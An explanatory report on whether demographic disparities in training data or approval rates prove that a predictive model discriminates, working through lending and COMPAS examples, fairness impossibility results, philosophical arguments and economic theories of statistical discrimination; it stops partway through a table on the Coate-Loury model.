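# Do group differences in training data or outcome rates prove that a predictive model discriminates?

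## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

A predictive model uses records of past cases to estimate how likely a person is to do something, such as repay a loan, do well in a job or miss a court date. Lenders, employers, courts and welfare agencies use these estimates to decide whom to accept, detain or investigate. The records usually differ between demographic groups, and the decisions often do too. Much research on algorithmic fairness treats the gap in decisions as the main sign of discrimination. Sargeant and Magnusson (2025) criticise this approach in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* as out of step with the law. People disagree about whether such gaps prove discrimination, partly because they use the same words for different things.

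Suppose a lender's model approves 70% of applicants from group A and 50% from group B. The lender built the model from its past loans, in which borrowers from group A had higher incomes and 95% of them repaid, compared with 88% from group B. The model has no information about which group an applicant belongs to. A rejected applicant from group B suspects discrimination. The lender replies that the model approved the people most likely to repay. These figures alone don't show who is right.

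Real versions of the case occur in American mortgage lending. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, examined confidential application records. Minority applicants tended to have lower credit scores and more debt relative to their means, and automated underwriting systems with no access to race approved them less often. Observable risk factors explained most of the gap in lenders' denials. A gap of 1 to 2 percentage points remained, and the researchers showed that risk factors missing from their data accounted for at least some of it. *The Determinants of Mortgage Denial*, a 2026 analysis of more than 30 million applications in public data, found a larger unexplained gap. After adjustment for the lender and the applicant's recorded finances, lenders were 7.8 percentage points more likely to deny a Black applicant than a White one. The size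 of an unexplained gap depends on which facts about applicants a researcher can see, so differences in the data may explain part of the difference between the two results.

### How a model reaches a decision

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) point out in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that "the algorithm" in such a case is two programs, which they call the trainer and the screener.

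The trainer uses a table of past borrowers, with one row per person. Most columns hold predictors, the information the model may use, such as income or existing debt. One column holds the label, the recorded outcome the model learns to predict, such as whether the person repaid. The trainer searches for the combination of predictors that best matches the labels. Kleinberg and colleagues illustrate this with police recruitment. If left- and right-handed officers performed equally well in the past, the trainer will not use handedness. If officers with degrees performed much better, it will probably use degrees. The designers then test the model on cases they held back from training.

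The result is the screener, which turns a new applicant's predictors into a score, here an estimated probability of repayment. The lender chooses a threshold, say 90%, and approves everyone who scores above it.

People make the most important choices before this computation starts. A police department that wants "good officers" has to pick a way to measure that. If it picks the number of arrests, the model will favour recruits who resemble officers with many arrests. Using rapport with residents instead may well produce a different list of recruits.

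### Five differences that are easy to confuse

A statement that "the groups differ in the data" can refer to several facts that have little to do with one another.

Groups can differ in how many of their members appear in the data. Kleinberg and colleagues predicted college grades using a survey of American students that included 4,274 White students and 469 Black students. These counts don't measure how well either group did at college, but a model usually predicts less accurately for a group when it has few examples from that group.

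Groups can differ in how a model's predictors are distributed. *Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2026) linked credit records to census and tax data for over 25 million people. About 91% of Americans have a credit file by age 30, and that share varies little by race, but credit scores differ more. In 2020 the average score was 719 for White people and 621 for Black people. If a lender's model takes the credit score as an input, this is a difference in a predictor.

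A group's *base rate* is the share of its members who have the outcome being predicted. Bakker and colleagues found that by age 30, 73% of Black Americans and 36% of White Americans had recently had a debt at least 90 days overdue. The two groups would therefore have very unequal base rates for a model trained to predict such delinquencies.

The *selection rate* is how often each group gets the favourable decision. At the imaginary lender, it is 70% for one group and 50% for the other. Complaints usually start with selection rates because outsiders can see them most easily. According to Bakker and colleagues, the median Black American's credit score is below the level needed for a conventional mortgage, so this cut-off alone excludes about half the group or more before a lender looks at anything else.

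A model can err more often, or in a different direction, for one group than for another. A score is calibrated within groups if people with the same score have the outcome equally often, whatever their group. The American credit score fails this test. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61% of Black people and 47% of White people fell seriously behind on a debt in the following four years. The score therefore understated the risk of Black borrowers relative to White ones, even though it gave Black borrowers lower scores on average.

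A low selection rate does not reliably show the direction of a model's mistakes. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues found the same pattern in an audit of about 80,000 loans from an online lending platform (*Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, 2025). The lender withheld its risk score, so they rebuilt a model from the same predictors. The rebuilt model underestimated the risk of default for Black borrowers and slightly overestimated it for women.

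In this report, "disparity" means any of these measured differences, regardless of its cause or whether it is lawful.

### Two legal meanings of discrimination

In one sense, every predictive model discriminates. *Relative notions of fairness*, a textbook chapter by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, begins by observing that many of these systems exist to treat different people differently. The law forbids discrimination in a narrower sense, and it does so in two main ways.

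In American law, disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. It includes penalising women because women on average leave the job sooner, even if that average is accurate. The British counterpart, direct discrimination, requires no intention to discriminate. It also includes treatment based on a criterion that corresponds exactly to a protected characteristic, as pregnancy does to being female.

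Disparate impact occurs when a rule does not mention a protected characteristic but disadvantages a protected group more than others, and the decision-maker cannot adequately justify it. For example, a running test for police recruits that most women fail has a disparate impact unless the job requires that speed. In British law the term is indirect discrimination, and the test for justification is whether the rule is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

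It is currently unclear whether disparate impact covers all American lending. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed it from the regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, effective July 21, 2026, according to the law firm Winthrop & Weinstine (*CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B*). Two organisations have challenged the Bureau's changes in federal court, according to an announcement for their lawyers (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

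In a disparate treatment case, a disparity is evidence about the reason for the decision. In a disparate impact case, the disparity is part of the wrong itself, and the open question is whether the lender can justify it. Someone who says that unequal approval rates "are" discrimination may have disparate impact in mind and be leaving out the possibility that the lender can justify them.

### The argument, premise by premise

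The case against reading discrimination straight off a disparity runs as follows.

1. Groups can differ in the outcome that a model predicts, for reasons outside the model.
2. When they do, a model that applies one standard to everybody will generally give the groups unequal results.
3. A disparity is therefore compatible with discrimination and also with its absence.
4. So a disparity alone does not prove discrimination.

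The premise about groups is empirical, and the evidence for it in American credit is strong. Bakker and colleagues traced the gap in scores mainly to delinquencies in young adulthood, most commonly on phone, television, electricity and gas bills. A mortgage lender's model did not cause those unpaid bills. But Kleinberg and colleagues observe that the average Black household has about a seventh of the wealth of the average White one, and they allow that the reality behind a dataset may itself be a product of discrimination. The premise is compatible with this, because it requires only that the difference existed before the lender's model did.

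"One standard" means the same scoring rule and the same threshold for every applicant. If fewer members of group B are likely to repay, and the score tracks repayment at all well, fewer of them will clear a 90% threshold. The word "generally" allows for exceptions, such as a threshold so low that everyone passes.

Unequal approval rates are compatible with both a single standard and a double standard. The imaginary lender's rates of 70% and 50% could come from a threshold of 90% for all applicants, or from thresholds of 90% for group A and 93% for group B. Equal approval rates don't rule out discrimination either, because a lender could produce them by holding the group with the better repayment record to a stricter threshold.

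Kleinberg and colleagues apply the conclusion to training data as well as to decisions. They write that systematic differences between groups in the predictors or the labels are "not by themselves proof that use of the data is discriminatory" in a legally relevant sense. The words "by themselves" matter because the same article describes at length how data can be flawed, for instance when the label records a biased manager's opinion of a worker instead of the worker's performance.

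### What "prove" can mean

If proof means final proof, the argument succeeds. A fact that could occur with or without discrimination cannot settle which of them happened.

Often, though, people use "prove" for evidence that makes a conclusion more probable. The argument establishes much less in this sense, because two explanations can both be compatible with a fact while one makes it far more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of lenders discriminate, that 90% of those show a gap of ten points or more, and that 60% of the other lenders show one too because base rates differ. By Bayes' rule, finding such a gap raises the probability that a given lender discriminates from 20% to about 27%. If only 10% of the non-discriminating lenders showed a gap that large, the probability would rise to about 69%. How strongly a disparity supports a conclusion of discrimination therefore depends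 on how large a gap one would expect from a fair lender with the same applicants. When the groups are known to have similar base rates, a big gap is hard to explain without discrimination.

The word also has a procedural use. A claimant may need only enough evidence to require an answer from the other side, which lawyers call a prima facie case. As Coots and colleagues describe American disparate impact claims, once the claimant ties a statistically significant disparity to a specific practice, the lender must justify that practice. Sargeant and Magnusson describe the British position more cautiously. They say a disparity may be a reason to ask whether discrimination has occurred, but it carries little legal weight until someone considers the context and any true differences between the groups.

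Many participants in *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), a study of how fair lending programmes work in practice, said that when a model fails their firm's own test for disparate impact, they look for another that performs about as well with a smaller gap between groups. *Relative notions of fairness* gives a further reason to investigate disparities, since a decision-maker might be using proxies, such as first names, to exclude a group on purpose. In both cases the disparity prompts an inquiry, and the argument from compatibility gives no reason to refuse it.

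### Attribution

A gap in scores between groups can come from the choice of outcome, the choice of inputs, the training procedure, or differences that existed before anyone built a model. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore treat detecting discrimination as a problem of attribution, that is, of determining which of these sources produced the gap.

They state this as an equation. Write *D* for the difference between the average of some quantity in the advantaged group and its average in the disadvantaged group. Let *f* be the outcome that truly matters, *g* the outcome that the designers chose to measure, *h* the best prediction of *g* available from the limited inputs they collected, and *t* the prediction that their training procedure actually delivers. Then

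*D*(*t*) = *D*(*f*) + [*D*(*g*) − *D*(*f*)] + [*D*(*h*) − *D*(*g*)] + [*D*(*t*) − *D*(*h*)].

Everything on the right cancels except *D*(*t*), so the equation is true by construction. It is useful because each term can be labeled with a source of the gap. Suppose the lender's scores differ by 12 points on average between groups A and B. The true difference in the probability of repayment might be 8 points. The lender's records might exaggerate it to 11 because they count some disputed payments as defaults. Missing information about rent payments might widen the gap to 13, and a quirk of training might narrow it to 12. The 12 points then consist of 8 that existed beforehand, 3 from the choice of outcome, 2 from the inputs and −1 from training. An auditor who saw only the total might attribute all or none of it to the model.

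The equation has limits. Nobody observes *f* directly, so separating a prior difference from a badly chosen outcome requires outside evidence. Because the terms compare averages, a model could misjudge many individuals within each group and still leave every term at zero. The equation also covers only the score. If a lender then applied a stricter threshold to group B, none of the four terms would include that double standard.

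Even so, attribution is easier with a model than with a loan officer, who may not know his own reasons. An investigator can retrain the model on a different outcome and see how much of the gap disappears, or compare the firm's choice of predictors with what its competitors collect. A third party can also rerun the training to check whether the firm used a needlessly inaccurate model that hurts one group. These checks all depend on the firm having kept its data, which Kleinberg and colleagues think the law should require. They do not consider any one of the checks sufficient proof on its own.

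## How one standard applied to unequal groups gives unequal results

A lender that applies one standard to groups with different repayment rates will usually have different approval rates and error rates for those groups. Both differences follow from arithmetic, as an invented example with round numbers can show.

### One lender, one threshold

Two groups, A and B, each send 1,000 applicants to a lender. The lender's model sorts them into three bands, with a 90%, 70% or 40% chance of repaying. Suppose these chances are exactly right in both groups, so the model's scores are calibrated. Group A has 500 people in the top band, 300 in the middle and 200 at the bottom. Group B has 200, 300 and 500. The lender approves everyone whose chance is above 60%, which means the top two bands.

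In group A, 450 people from the top band, 210 from the middle and 80 from the bottom would repay, a total of 740. In group B, the numbers are 180, 210 and 200, a total of 590.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Would repay (base rate) | 740 of 1,000 (74%) | 590 of 1,000 (59%) |
| Approved (selection rate) | 800 of 1,000 (80%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) |
| Repay, among those approved | 660 of 800 (82.5%) | 390 of 500 (78%) |
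| Refused, among good payers | 80 of 740 (10.8%) | 200 of 590 (33.9%) |
| Approved, among defaulters | 140 of 260 (53.8%) | 110 of 410 (26.8%) |

The lender refuses good payers from group B about three times as often as good payers from group A. All the good payers it refuses are in the bottom band, where it refuses everyone, and a larger share of group B's good payers are in that band. The gap therefore doesn't come from a stricter rule for group B, though the two percentages alone might suggest one. The last row has the same cause. A larger share of group A's defaulters are in the upper bands, so a larger share of them get loans.

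The repayment rate among approved borrowers also differs, although the threshold is the same. Group B's rate is lower because a larger share of its approved applicants come from the 70% band. This difference could be mistaken for evidence that the lender set a lower threshold for group B, so testing for unequal thresholds requires more than comparing average repayment rates.

The lender could remove some of these gaps, but only by applying a double standard. To approve 80% of group B, it would have to lend to 300 people in that group's bottom band while refusing everyone in group A's. To refuse good payers equally often in both groups, it would have to approve about 340 of the 500 people in group B's bottom band. That would open another gap, because it would then approve 77% of group B's defaulters and 54% of group A's. Under either change, two applicants with the same 40% chance would get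 different answers because of their group.

*Relative notions of fairness* describes a narrow view of equality of opportunity, which only requires a decision-maker to treat similar people similarly. On this view, the lender has done nothing wrong if the uneven rates result from a relevant standard. The chapter also points out that the view demands little, since an employer who picked applicants for their willingness to accept low pay would satisfy it too.

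### Chouldechova's identity

The gaps in the table are not a quirk of the numbers. As Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed, a group's base rate and its error rates are tied together by an equation. In lending terms, it uses four quantities:

- *p* is the group's base rate.
- *PPV*, the positive predictive value, is the share of approved applicants who repay.
- *TPR*, the true positive rate, is the share of good payers whom the lender approves.
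- *FPR*, the false positive rate, is the share of defaulters whom the lender approves.

The equation is

*FPR* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *PPV*)/*PPV* × *TPR*.

In a group of *N* people, *pN* are good payers, and the lender approves *TPR* × *pN* of them. For each approved good payer, there are (1 − *PPV*)/*PPV* approved defaulters. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of approved defaulters, and dividing that by the total number of defaulters, (1 − *p*)*N*, gives the false positive rate.

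For group A, the first factor is 0.74/0.26, or about 2.846. The second is 0.175/0.825, or about 0.212. The third is 660/740, or about 0.892. Their product is 0.538, which matches the 53.8% in the table.

Suppose that two groups have different base rates and that approval is equally reliable in both, so *PPV* is the same. Only the first factor then differs between the groups, so the true positive rates and the false positive rates can't both match unless the lender approves no defaulters at all. The derivation doesn't depend on how the lender chose whom to approve, so the same constraint applies to a loan officer working from intuition and to a model.

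Calibration does not guarantee equal PPV, as Chouldechova also points out. In the table, PPV is 82.5% for one group and 78% for the other. PPV can differ because it depends on how each group's scores are spread out above the threshold, as well as on what each score means.

### The impossibility theorem

A related result covers scores directly, without any threshold. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered three conditions that people had proposed as tests of fairness:

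1. Calibration within groups, in a strict form: of the people in each group who get a score of 70%, 70% have the outcome, and likewise for every other score.
2. Balance for the positive class: people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
3. Balance for the negative class: people who don't have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

They proved that a score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the available data allow perfect prediction.

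The three-band lender meets the first condition but fails the other two. Borrowers who repay have an average score of 79% in group A and 66% in group B, while defaulters average 60% in group A and 49% in group B.

A short proof follows from a step in Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*. Let *μ* be a group's base rate, *s*₁ the average score of its good payers and *s*₀ the average score of its defaulters. The average score of the whole group is *μs*₁ + (1 − *μ*)*s*₀. Strict calibration makes this average equal to *μ*, because each score matches the share of people at that score who repay. Setting the two equal and solving gives

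*μ* = *s*₀ / (*s*₀ + 1 − *s*₁).

If both balance conditions hold, *s*₀ and *s*₁ are the same in both groups, so *μ* must be the same too. The formula fails only under perfect prediction, when *s*₀ is 0 and *s*₁ is 1.

When base rates are equal, a score can meet all three conditions, for instance if everyone gets the same score, but it won't necessarily do so. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three only when base rates are close to equal or prediction is close to perfect.

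Calibration and equal error rates can be partly reconciled. A calibrated score can equalise one of the two error rates, but according to *Algorithmic Fairness with Monotone Likelihood Ratios*, the known method essentially randomises some people's predictions, which the paper calls disturbing. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, propose a weaker relative of calibration, called Spanning, that is compatible with equal error rates. A lender who adopted it would give up some of what calibration guarantees.

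The theorem implies that when base rates differ, every calibrated but imperfect model will fail at least one balance condition. Such a failure alone therefore doesn't show whether a lender is fair.

### The COMPAS dispute

These results came out of a public argument about COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It scores defendants from 1 to 10 using a questionnaire about matters such as prior arrests, employment, housing and crime among friends and family. The questionnaire does not ask about race. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants.

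ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters matched scores from Broward County, Florida, for 2013 and 2014 with later criminal records. They counted a score of 5 or more as "higher risk" and a new arrest within two years as reoffending. A false positive is a person whom the tool rated higher risk but who did not reoffend.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
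| --- | --- | --- |
| Reoffended (base rate) | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| Rated higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Rated low risk, among those who reoffended | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Reoffended, among those rated higher risk | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

ProPublica emphasised the second and third rows. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied in July 2016 that the last row was the relevant comparison, because it showed that a higher-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. Other researchers found that the scores were roughly calibrated by race. ProPublica had reported the 63% and 59% itself, so the two sides mostly agreed about the numbers but disagreed about which of them measured bias.

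Both sets of numbers could be right. Chouldechova's identity shows that the error rates had to differ because the base rates were unequal and the predictive values were similar. Chouldechova calculated that COMPAS would have had to miss around 70% of Black reoffenders, up from 28%, to bring the false positive rate for Black defendants down to the White rate while keeping predictive values equal.

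ProPublica's error rates did show that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool's mistakes harmed Black defendants more often than White ones. If a higher-risk rating adds a fixed amount of time to a sentence, the average extra time for people who would not reoffend differs between the two groups by that amount multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If the rating added 12 months, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about two and a half months more on average than their White counterparts. But where a high score brings help instead of punishment, a false positive may be a benefit.

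The error rates could not show that COMPAS applied a different rule to Black defendants, because a single rule would also have produced a gap. ProPublica also found that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score than White defendants with the same age, sex, criminal history, type of charge and later reoffending. This looks like stronger evidence, but the comparison left out other factors that the COMPAS questionnaire covers, such as employment and housing. A single scoring rule could produce the 45% difference if Black and White defendants gave different answers to those questions. The comparison doesn't settle whether a court should rely on such answers.

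Northpointe's figures showed that a higher-risk rating meant about the same thing for both groups, but not that the questions were appropriate or that the gap had to be so large. The identity proves that some gap was unavoidable given those predictive values, but a more accurate tool could have had a smaller one, and COMPAS misclassified about 35% of the defendants in ProPublica's data. Both sides also treated arrests as crimes, which is a serious problem if police are more likely to catch offenders from one group.

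*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in building ProPublica's dataset had inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the mistake changes the base rates and predictive values that ProPublica's critics relied on, but has little effect on ProPublica's main numbers, the false positive and false negative rates.

### People, coins and rooms

The philosopher Brian Hedden argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) that most of the competing measures are not requirements of fairness, so a model can violate them without being unfair to anyone because of their group. He disagrees with the many writers who concluded from the theorem that a model builder must trade one kind of fairness against another.

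He imagines a population in which each person gets a weighted coin at random, labeled with its true chance of landing heads. The people then go at random into one of two rooms. A predictor uses the number on each coin's label as its score and predicts heads if the score is above 50%. It ignores the rooms, and no other method could be expected to do better.

Suppose room A has 12 people with coins labelled 75% and 8 with coins labelled 12.5%. Room B has 10 people with 60% coins and 10 with 40% coins. If the coins land heads exactly as often as labelled, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal.

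The predictor's results still differ between the rooms. It wrongly predicts heads for 30% of the tails people in room A and 40% of those in room B. It misses 10% of the heads people in room A and 40% in room B. Its predictions of heads are correct 75% of the time in room A and 60% in room B, and it makes 4 mistakes in room A and 8 in room B. It also predicts heads at different rates in the two rooms. Hedden lists eleven statistical criteria from the literature, and the predictor violates all of them except calibration within groups, which it satisfies because a coin labelled 60% has the same chance of landing heads in either room.

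The rooms differ because room A holds mostly clear cases and room B holds close calls, which any fair predictor will get wrong more often. A fair predictor cannot violate a criterion that is necessary for fairness. This predictor is fair and violates ten criteria, so Hedden concludes that none of the ten is necessary. The argument goes further than the impossibility theorem in one respect, because the gaps appear even though the rooms have equal base rates.

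Hedden accepts that rooms are unlike races or sexes. Nobody has suffered centuries of oppression for being in room B, and being there doesn't affect how a coin lands. But he says one clear counterexample, however artificial, is enough to refute a claim of necessity. He also offers a version with real behaviour, in which any perfectly calibrated model of loan default is applied to borrowers sent into two rooms at random. Depending on who ends up in which room, the model may violate the same ten criteria, even if the borrowers' circumstances were unjust.

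I think the reply succeeds as logic, but it leaves something out about evidence.

If thousands of people were randomly assigned to each room, the error rates would be nearly equal. A large gap between real groups therefore has some cause, though that cause may be innocent. Hedden writes that a violation of one of the ten criteria can be some evidence of unfairness, and that the strength of this evidence depends on the base rates and on how many clear and unclear cases each group contains.

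Another objection is that coin predictions have no consequences, so they cannot be unfair. Hedden answers that even if the predictions carried prizes, the predictor would still not be treating anyone differently because of their room. He also distinguishes a prediction from its use, since a fair score can be used in an unjust policy. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) uses this distinction to question the whole debate. He argues that the statistical properties of algorithms have at best an unclear relationship with what happens to people, and that assessing harm requires looking at the organisations that use them. This is compatible with Hedden's claim but makes it less useful to a lender who wants to defend a decision.

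Some critics reject even calibration, which Hedden kept as a requirement of fairness. *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* denies that fairness requires it, using a comparison with hiring. Hedden's own paper contains a difficult case in which the coins have no labels, but everyone knows that all the coins in room A land heads 10% of the time and all those in room B 30% of the time. A predictor can then be calibrated within each room only by using room membership. If fairness also requires a predictor to ignore group membership, the two requirements conflict. Hedden would be inclined to give up the requirement to ignore group membership, but the law on disparate treatment often supports keeping it.

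### Hellman's defence of error rates

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the legal scholar Deborah Hellman defends a modified form of the comparison that ProPublica made. She starts from the difference between what to believe and what to do. In her example, a baby may have been near a bat, and the doctor thinks it very unlikely that the baby has rabies but recommends treatment anyway because untreated rabies is fatal. The doctor bases the belief on the probability of rabies and the decision to treat on the harm each possible mistake would cause. Hellman argues that equal predictive value concerns belief, whereas complaints about fairness usually concern action.

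She therefore looks at the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate. A criminal court tolerates many wrongful acquittals to avoid one wrongful conviction, while airport security tolerates many needless searches to avoid missing one terrorist. A court that applied its usual balance to White defendants and the airport's balance to Black defendants would plainly be discriminating. In ProPublica's data, the ratio is about 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for White defendants, which looks like this kind of discrimination.

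The three-band lender weighs its two kinds of mistake identically for everyone, by using one threshold. Yet the share of defaulters it approves, divided by the share of good payers it refuses, is about 5 for group A and 0.8 for group B. This ratio depends on the mix of cases as well as the rule, so a difference between groups can make it look as if the lender weighs mistakes differently for each when it doesn't. Hellman concedes the point with an example. If police arrested the first 100 people they met on the street, a court should end up with a very different ratio from the one it gets when police arrest only people they have strong reason to suspect.

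Hellman still holds that a gap in the ratio is a reason to spend money checking whether the data are accurate, and to ask whether the model is carrying an earlier injustice forward. Hedden's argument doesn't refute this, and the two positions are closer than they first appear, since both writers treat the gap as possible evidence of unfairness rather than as unfairness in itself. Hellman adds that where base rates are known to differ, finding a gap may barely change the probability that something is wrong with the model, but it still shows how many people an undetected fault would hurt, which can justify an expensive check.

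### Base-rate tracking

In 2022, the philosopher Benjamin Eva proposed a criterion called base-rate tracking, under which the gap between two groups' average scores should equal the gap between their base rates. Eva (2024) explains the motivation in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*. A model should treat groups differently only as far as they differ in the outcome. He thinks it would also be unfair to give men and women similar scores if women reoffended much less than men.

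The three-band lender meets the criterion. Its average scores are 74% and 59%, a gap of 15 points, and its base rates differ by the same amount. Now suppose the lender relabels the bottom band with a score of 10%, although 40% of the people in it still repay. A given score still means the same thing in both groups, so the scores meet the looser definition of calibration, which requires only that. But they fail the criterion, because the average scores fall to 68% and 44%. The 15-point difference in repayment has become a 24-point difference in scores, since group B has more people in the mislabelled band. If the lender used scores to set interest rates, the mislabelling would raise the average rate more for group B than for group A.

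Strict calibration requires the score itself to be accurate. Stewart and colleagues proved that any strictly calibrated score also satisfies base-rate tracking, which requires the gap between groups' average scores to match the gap between their base rates. But a score can satisfy base-rate tracking without being strictly calibrated. In one of their examples, two groups have base rates of 2/3 and 1/3, and a model gives everyone in the first group a score of 5/6 and everyone in the second 1/2. The groups differ by 1/3 in both scores and base rates, but every score is too high by 1/6. Eva leaves open whether to compare differences or ratios, and in this example the differences match but the ratios don't.

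Base-rate tracking is weaker than calibration but still subject to the impossibility result. Stewart and colleagues showed that neither form of it is compatible with both balance conditions unless base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. The criterion also depends on accurate base rates. If the records exaggerate how often one group defaults, a model can match the recorded rate exactly and still treat that group unfairly.

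### A calibrated score can still be unfair

Hedden says calibration is probably not sufficient for fairness, even though it is the one measure his argument does not rule out as a requirement. The same lending example shows why a calibrated model can still be unfair.

Suppose the lender ignores everything about its applicants except their neighbourhood, and the two groups live in different neighbourhoods. The best score it can give each applicant is their neighbourhood's average repayment rate, which is 74% for everyone in group A and 59% for everyone in group B. These scores are strictly calibrated, because 74% of those scored 74% repay, as do 59% of those scored 59%. They also satisfy base-rate tracking. With the same 60% threshold as before, the lender approves all of group A and none of group B. It refuses 200 people from group B who have a 90% chance of repaying and lends to 200 from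 group A who have a 40% chance.

The lender never used group membership and held everyone to one threshold, but it discarded the information that would have let good applicants from group B stand out. This also costs the lender money. With all three bands, it made 1,300 loans and had 250 defaults. Now it makes 1,000 loans and has 260 defaults. Choosing a cruder score that gives worse results needs some explanation, and one possibility is that the lender wanted to exclude group B.

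A less extreme version would be harder to notice. Suppose the original lender also has records of rent payments, which split the bottom band in both groups into two-fifths with an 85% chance of repaying and three-fifths with a 10% chance. If the lender used these records, it would approve 80 more people from group A and 200 more from group B. The share of good payers it refused would fall from 10.8% to 1.6% in group A and from 33.9% to 5.1% in group B. The scores are calibrated whether or not the lender uses the records.

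So the lender in the first table may be innocent, or it may have left out the rent records because it knew which applicants they would help. Its approval rates, error rates and calibration would be the same in both cases. To tell the two cases apart, an investigator would have to find out what other information the lender had and why it didn't use it.

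## Statistical discrimination: judging individuals by group averages

The lender that scored applicants only by neighbourhood gave each one the neighbourhood's average. Economists call this statistical discrimination, which means using group averages to judge individuals when information about them is incomplete. They have studied it since the 1970s, mostly in hiring.

An older theory treated discrimination as a matter of taste. In 1957, the economist Gary Becker described employers who dislike dealing with certain people and will give up income to avoid them. He also proposed detecting such discrimination with an outcome test, which compares how the people selected from each group turn out. But Aigner and Cain (1977) explain in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets* that employers without the taste could hire the underpaid workers, earn more and eventually drive the others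 out of business. Taste alone therefore does not easily explain why wage gaps last in competitive markets.

Edmund Phelps (1972) and Kenneth Arrow (1973) offered explanations of discrimination that don't require prejudice. The employers in their models only want to make money, but they can't directly observe how productive an applicant is, so they use group membership as a clue. Economists often cite the two papers together, but Phelps took a difference between groups as given, while Arrow showed how employers' beliefs could create one (Fang and Moro, *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, 2010).

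### Phelps's formula

Suppose an employer tests applicants, and the scores measure ability with some random error. The employer's best estimate of a person's ability is then

expected ability = (1 − *g*) × group mean + *g* × test score.

Here *g* is the reliability of the test, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in ability. The employer can ignore the group if *g* is 1, but if *g* is 0, the scores are uninformative and the employer's best estimate of each person's ability is their group's mean.

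Suppose *g* = 0.5 and the mean is 60 in group A and 50 in group B. If one applicant from each group scores 70, the employer rates the applicant from A at 65 and the one from B at 60. A score of 70 is further above the mean in group B, so luck probably contributed more to the score of the applicant from B. If the inputs are right, people from B who score 70 have an average ability of 60.

If one person from each group has a true ability of 70, their scores would each average 70 over many tests, but their ratings would average 65 for the person from A and 60 for the person from B. Both are rated below their ability because the test is imprecise, and the person from B is underrated by twice as much. The gap between their average ratings is (1 − *g*) times the difference in group means, so it would shrink from 5 points to 1 if the test's reliability rose to 0.9.

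The employer treats people with equal *expected* ability equally, but gives different ratings to people from different groups who have equal scores or equal true ability. Aigner and Cain do not count this as economic discrimination, because each group's average pay matches its average productivity. They argue that equal pay for equal scores would discriminate against group A. Yet they call the inequality between equally able workers "profoundly disturbing", since they think the other group's lower mean usually comes from discrimination in schooling and other training before work. They also accept that the law may define discrimination differently.

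### A test that is noisier for one group

Phelps's other mechanism works even when the groups have the same average ability, as long as the test is more reliable for one of them. Phelps mostly assumed that tests were more reliable for Black workers. Aigner and Cain assumed the opposite, citing evidence that an American college entrance test predicted grades less reliably for Black students.

Suppose both groups have a mean of 60, but *g* is 0.8 for A and 0.4 for B. A score of 80 gets a rating of 76 in group A and 68 in group B. A score of 40 gets 44 in A and 52 in B. High scorers in B are therefore rated lower than people in A with the same score, and low scorers are rated higher, though the average rating is 60 in both groups.

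These effects don't cancel when the employer hires only from the top. An applicant from A needs a score above 72.5 to be rated above 70, while one from B needs a score above 85. If ability follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10, the employer hires about 13% of group A and 6% of group B, although 16% of each group have a true ability above 70. Competition for jobs makes this worse. Fang and Moro describe a model by Cornell and Welch in which the probability that every job goes to the group with the more informative signals approaches one as the number of candidates per job grows. The advantage reverses when the cutoff is low. If a rating above 50 were enough, the employer would hire 87% of A and 94% of B.

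A large gap in selection rates can arise between groups with equal base rates, even when the employer requires the same expected ability of everyone. Applying this single standard does not automatically make the practice lawful, because the employer demands a higher test score from members of group B on the basis of their group membership, which is disparate treatment in American law.

### Beliefs that come true

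In Arrow's model, employers must pay to find out whether a worker is skilled. Suppose a skilled worker produces $100,000 a year and each check costs $10,000. If half of a group is skilled, an employer makes two checks on average to find one skilled worker, and competition sets that worker's wage at $80,000. If only a quarter is skilled, it takes four checks on average and the wage is $60,000. If unskilled jobs pay $50,000 and training costs $25,000, training is worth the cost for members of the first group but not the second. Employers' low estimate of a group can therefore discourage its members from acquiring the skill.

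Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury developed this idea in 1993. In their model, two groups face the same training costs, and employers see only an imperfect test result.

Of skilled workers, 40% clearly pass the test and 60% get an unclear result. Of unskilled workers, 80% clearly fail and 20% get an unclear result. A skilled job pays $10,000 more than an unskilled one. The employer loses twice as much by putting an unskilled worker in a skilled job as it gains by putting a skilled worker there, so it gives the job to someone with an unclear result only if that person is at least two-thirds likely to be skilled.

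| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share that employers believe is skilled | 70% | 20% |
| Skilled, among those with unclear results | 87.5% | 43% |
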